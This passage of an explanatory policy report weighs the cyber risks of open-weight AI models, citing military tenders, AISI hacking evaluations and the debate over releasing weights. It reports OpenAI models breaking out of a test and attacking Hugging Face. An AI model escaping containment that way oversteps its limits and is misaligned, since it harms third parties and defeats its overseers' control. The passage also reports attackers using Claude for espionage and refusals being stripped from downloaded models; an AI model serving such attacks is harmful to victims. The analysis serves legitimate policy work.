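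Neither China nor the United States seems to have got far with military uses of Llama at that stage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT as demonstrated but not deployed. It lists Defense Llama, a version that the American firm Scale AI built for command and targeting staff, the same way.

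Chinese military buyers then turned to Chinese models. A dozen army tenders that Reuters saw in 2025 mentioned using DeepSeek, while only one named Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents from six months of that year that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. The two counts cover different sets of the army's own purchasing documents.

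In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province issued one of these notices, seeking a cyber range, a network for practising attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", as quoted in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A July 2026 notice required the same two abilities, again with DeepSeek. That notice appears in a joint investigation by two US congressional committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November.

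IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes other notices that the committees found. In January 2026 the military wanted servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for four families of Chinese models to work on an internal network without internet access. A developer cannot see what happens on such a network. A third notice, from July, sought a model for a harmless purpose, helping to write and check medical records.

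This evidence shows what the Chinese army wanted to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of its requests from 2023 and 2024 and treats them as a guide to its priorities and ambitions. A request doesn't show that anyone delivered the system, or that it worked. The House committees had strong reason to publicise a Chinese attack using DeepSeek, but did not identify one.

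The committees also reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit had visited the headquarters of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), most recently in August. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Z.ai and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. Z.ai delayed releasing its model weights that same month. A company can be cautious about what the public downloads and still help its own country's army, as American AI companies do.

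Hosting a model does not keep it out of military research either. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, had already judged it very likely that the Chinese army used both American and Chinese models for intelligence work. The army's patent applications described processing satellite images and writing reports from public sources.

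### Criminals and armed groups

Sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots that don't refuse requests since at least 2023. That year, the security firm SlashNext reported on WormGPT, whose seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Advertisements are weak evidence of use, since sellers may exaggerate what their tools do and buyers may find them useless.

Security practitioners see criminals using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out some steps of an attack. One practitioner, Sanabria, writes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that he has seen little evidence that attackers commonly use AI to create exploits for unknown flaws. He suspects that they don't need to, because exploiting flaws that are years old still earns them enough money. He adds that criminals would adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job.

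The best-documented attack run largely by AI involved a hosted model. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had conducted an espionage campaign almost entirely with its model, Claude. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first such campaign on a large scale. Anthropic's checks failed to stop the campaign at the start, but they let the company discover it, ban the accounts and warn others. Had the attackers used a downloaded model, investigators would have had to work backwards from the victims' networks, as they do after other attacks. In August 2026 suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen doesn't name the model those tools used.

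Counts of known cases will therefore make hosted models look worse than open-weight ones, for the same reason that spyware counts make open countries look worse than closed ones. There seems to be no well-documented case of an armed group using an open-weight model in an attack, but this is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecasts that AI-enabled intrusion tools are highly likely to spread to more state and non-state actors.

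### How far behind the best downloadable models are

Evaluators measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models by finding the hosted model whose score an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. AISI does this for hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compares general ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI collects its own comparisons in *Open-weight models*.

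| Evaluator and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on long attacks against simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
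| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The newest estimate of the gap in hacking ability is about half a year. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models have caught up somewhat by that measure. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

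The gap in months between hosted and open-weight models also depends on how reliably a model must succeed. AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, was the first to complete it, in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts. Measured by first success, the gap was about three months. But the two best hosted models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average.

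The same joint test found a wider gap in writing exploits. The evaluators gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading American models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

These measurements show how long ago hosted models were as capable as the best open-weight model is now, but they can't show when an open-weight model will match today's hosted models. AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

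### What hosted models could do by December 2026

The next jump was larger. AISI had built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. They were told only to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

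Real networks would be harder to attack in some respects. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users and no old equipment. But AISI thinks that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results.

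AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, so the test is a good guide to what somebody could do with a downloaded model of the same ability, but not to what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. AISI was already publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra in late September. If the gap of six to seven months held from then, an open-weight model would reach Astra's level in the spring of 2027. The gap could be shorter or longer after a jump of this size.

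### How much protection a six-month gap gives

Suppose hosted models gain a dangerous ability and their providers refuse to let attackers use it. If an open-weight model matches them six months later and defenders need nine months to repair their systems, attackers have the ability for three months before the repairs are finished. Without the refusals, they would have had it for nine months.

The exposure equals the repair time minus the gap, or zero if the gap is longer. If repairs take nine months, a four-month gap would leave five months of exposure. A six-month gap would also leave five months if the defenders started two months late. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would cut three months of exposure to two and a half.

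Refusal may achieve more than these figures suggest. If defenders repair their systems at a steady rate over the nine months, two-thirds are repaired by the time the open-weight model appears. The average system is then exposed for half a month, compared with four and a half months if attackers had had the tool from the start. Refusal would have removed eight-ninths of the exposure.

But some systems never get repaired, such as an old hospital machine whose manufacturer has closed. For those, refusal only postpones the attack by six months. The example also assumes that hosted providers catch every attacker and that nobody steals the weights. The campaign that Anthropic reported shows that the first assumption is false.

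Repairs can also help attackers. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code is public before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai's two weeks of extra safety work had not prevented this. Users are also slow to install updates, as many WannaCry victims were with the patch for EternalBlue. Defenders may therefore have to repair some software within days, while other systems will still take years.

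### Arguments for publishing the weights

The argument from defence was tested in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Accounts differ on how far the models got. The Decoder wrote that Hugging Face fended off the attack with real effort, while Booz Allen describes a completed intrusion into Hugging Face's network.

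Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since an AI company with skilled engineers gains a good deal from a strong model it can run immediately, while a hospital with two technicians may gain very little.

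States without their own AI industry have a similar interest. A small country can buy access to an American hosted model, but the provider or the US government can end that access, perhaps during a crisis. If the country downloads a model instead, its cyber defence team can keep working and the sensitive data it analyses stay in the country. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models got less far than the newest hosted ones.

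The same reasoning applies to large customers. One of the judges who upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic feared that a constrained model might shut down unexpectedly. A military that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on the supplier to keep it available and can remove constraints it dislikes, which may be good or bad depending on the military.

Outside scrutiny is the least disputed advantage of open weights. Some safety research, including work by AISI's staff, requires access to the weights. A hosted provider can grant researchers this access, but it chooses the researchers and sets the terms. But open access does not guarantee that anyone will find a problem. The House committees concluded that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

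### Arguments against

Being able to recall a model matters most when its developer learns of abuse. If Anthropic finds that customers are using a hosted model to attack hospitals, it can quickly change the model. If Moonshot AI finds the same abuse of its open-weight model Kimi K3, it can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. AISI calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

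Nobody screens the users either, and a person can download weights without giving a name, explaining a purpose or paying. Even loosely regulated arms dealers know who their customers are. The spyware trade left invoices and export licences that investigators could later find, and a government could punish the seller. The committees found that much of the use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy is hard to track, even though the companies using them were ordinary ones with no reason to hide it.

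The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain hosted models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open-weight models yet. Any review of those models would have to happen before release, because the weights cannot be withdrawn afterwards.

Much of the dispute is about whether a given model helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders may gain more when software makers issue updates quickly, because they can search their own code first and fix what they find for everyone. Attackers have the advantage with equipment that nobody updates. A commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to what people still add, such as niche skills or help from insiders.

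RUSI's commentary also argues that Mythos was one of a class of capabilities likely to spread, so containing a single model would achieve little. That is a stronger reason to prepare for the spread than to speed it up. Developers could wait to publish a model's weights until hosted models of similar ability have been in use long enough for defenders to respond. Researchers and small states would get each model some months later but keep most of the benefits.

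### Would American restraint only send users to Chinese models?

The House committees argue that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance, and their first recommendation is to build one. Their examples of displacement are the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer support, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States and paid the developer nothing.

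No American supplier had refused these companies. They could have bought a hosted model for customer support, and the committees list cost and customisation among the reasons they didn't. The cases support the claim that customers who want cheap downloadable models will get them from whoever publishes them. But the argument for withholding weights is about people who want to do harm, and none of these cases involves such people.

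A would-be attacker can find a substitute, since the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are free to download. The share who find one, f in the earlier formula, is therefore close to 1. American restraint delays when they get it. Suppose an ability is useful to attackers for two years before defences make it worthless. A six-month wait removes a quarter of that time, so q is 0.75, and harm falls by a quarter if the Chinese model is equally harmful per use.

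With drones and spyware, one worry was that the second seller would monitor less than the first, which would raise k, the harm per use. That worry applies when an American company refuses a customer for its hosted model, but not when it decides whether to publish weights, because nobody monitors a published American model either. For attackers, k would then be about 1, and the delay would be a clear gain.

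American restraint probably did not cause the Chinese releases either. The committees describe open-weight distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money and policy, to make other countries dependent. Chinese drone makers also had their own reasons to export while Washington held back. American refusals did not push the Chinese army from Llama to DeepSeek. The army could still download Llama, whatever its licence said, and the tenders came after strong Chinese models were available.

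The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and Reuters' review of military papers is consistent with that. If so, American developers help Chinese open-weight models catch up by selling access to hosted models without noticing who is copying them. Monitoring those customers better would then keep Chinese models further behind, whether or not anyone in the United States publishes weights. The committees are led by Republicans who favour a hard line on China, and estimates of how much Chinese developers have gained from copying differ widely.

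The stronger argument for American releases is about influence. Companies and governments that build their systems on Chinese models may find it expensive to switch, as American phone carriers did after installing equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. This argument concerns which country others depend on, and it gives no reason to think that publishing the most dangerous American models would reduce attacks.

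### Cost, copying and crews compared with drones

The seller of an armed drone can still limit its use after the sale by withholding munitions, spare parts and crew training. The developer of an open-weight model has nothing comparable to withhold after release, and anyone who has the model can copy it at almost no cost.

The skill gap between operators has shrunk quickly. AISI estimates that the attack on The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and until 2026 an attacker had to find such an expert. GPT-6.2 Astra got into a much harder network in less time, given only a one-line objective. The people AI replaces sometimes objected to what they were asked to do, as one former NSA analyst did over hacking for the United Arab Emirates. An open-weight model may refuse such work when it is released, but the person running it can have the refusals removed.

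Computer chips are the closest equivalent to the drone's spare parts. The largest models run on expensive servers, which a government can stop at a border. The Emerging Technology Observatory uses the Chinese army's purchasing notices to argue for limiting China's access to advanced American chips. Such controls slow a large military programme more than they slow a small gang, which can rent computing power or run a smaller model. They also weaken as models become more efficient. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best systems from a year or less before.
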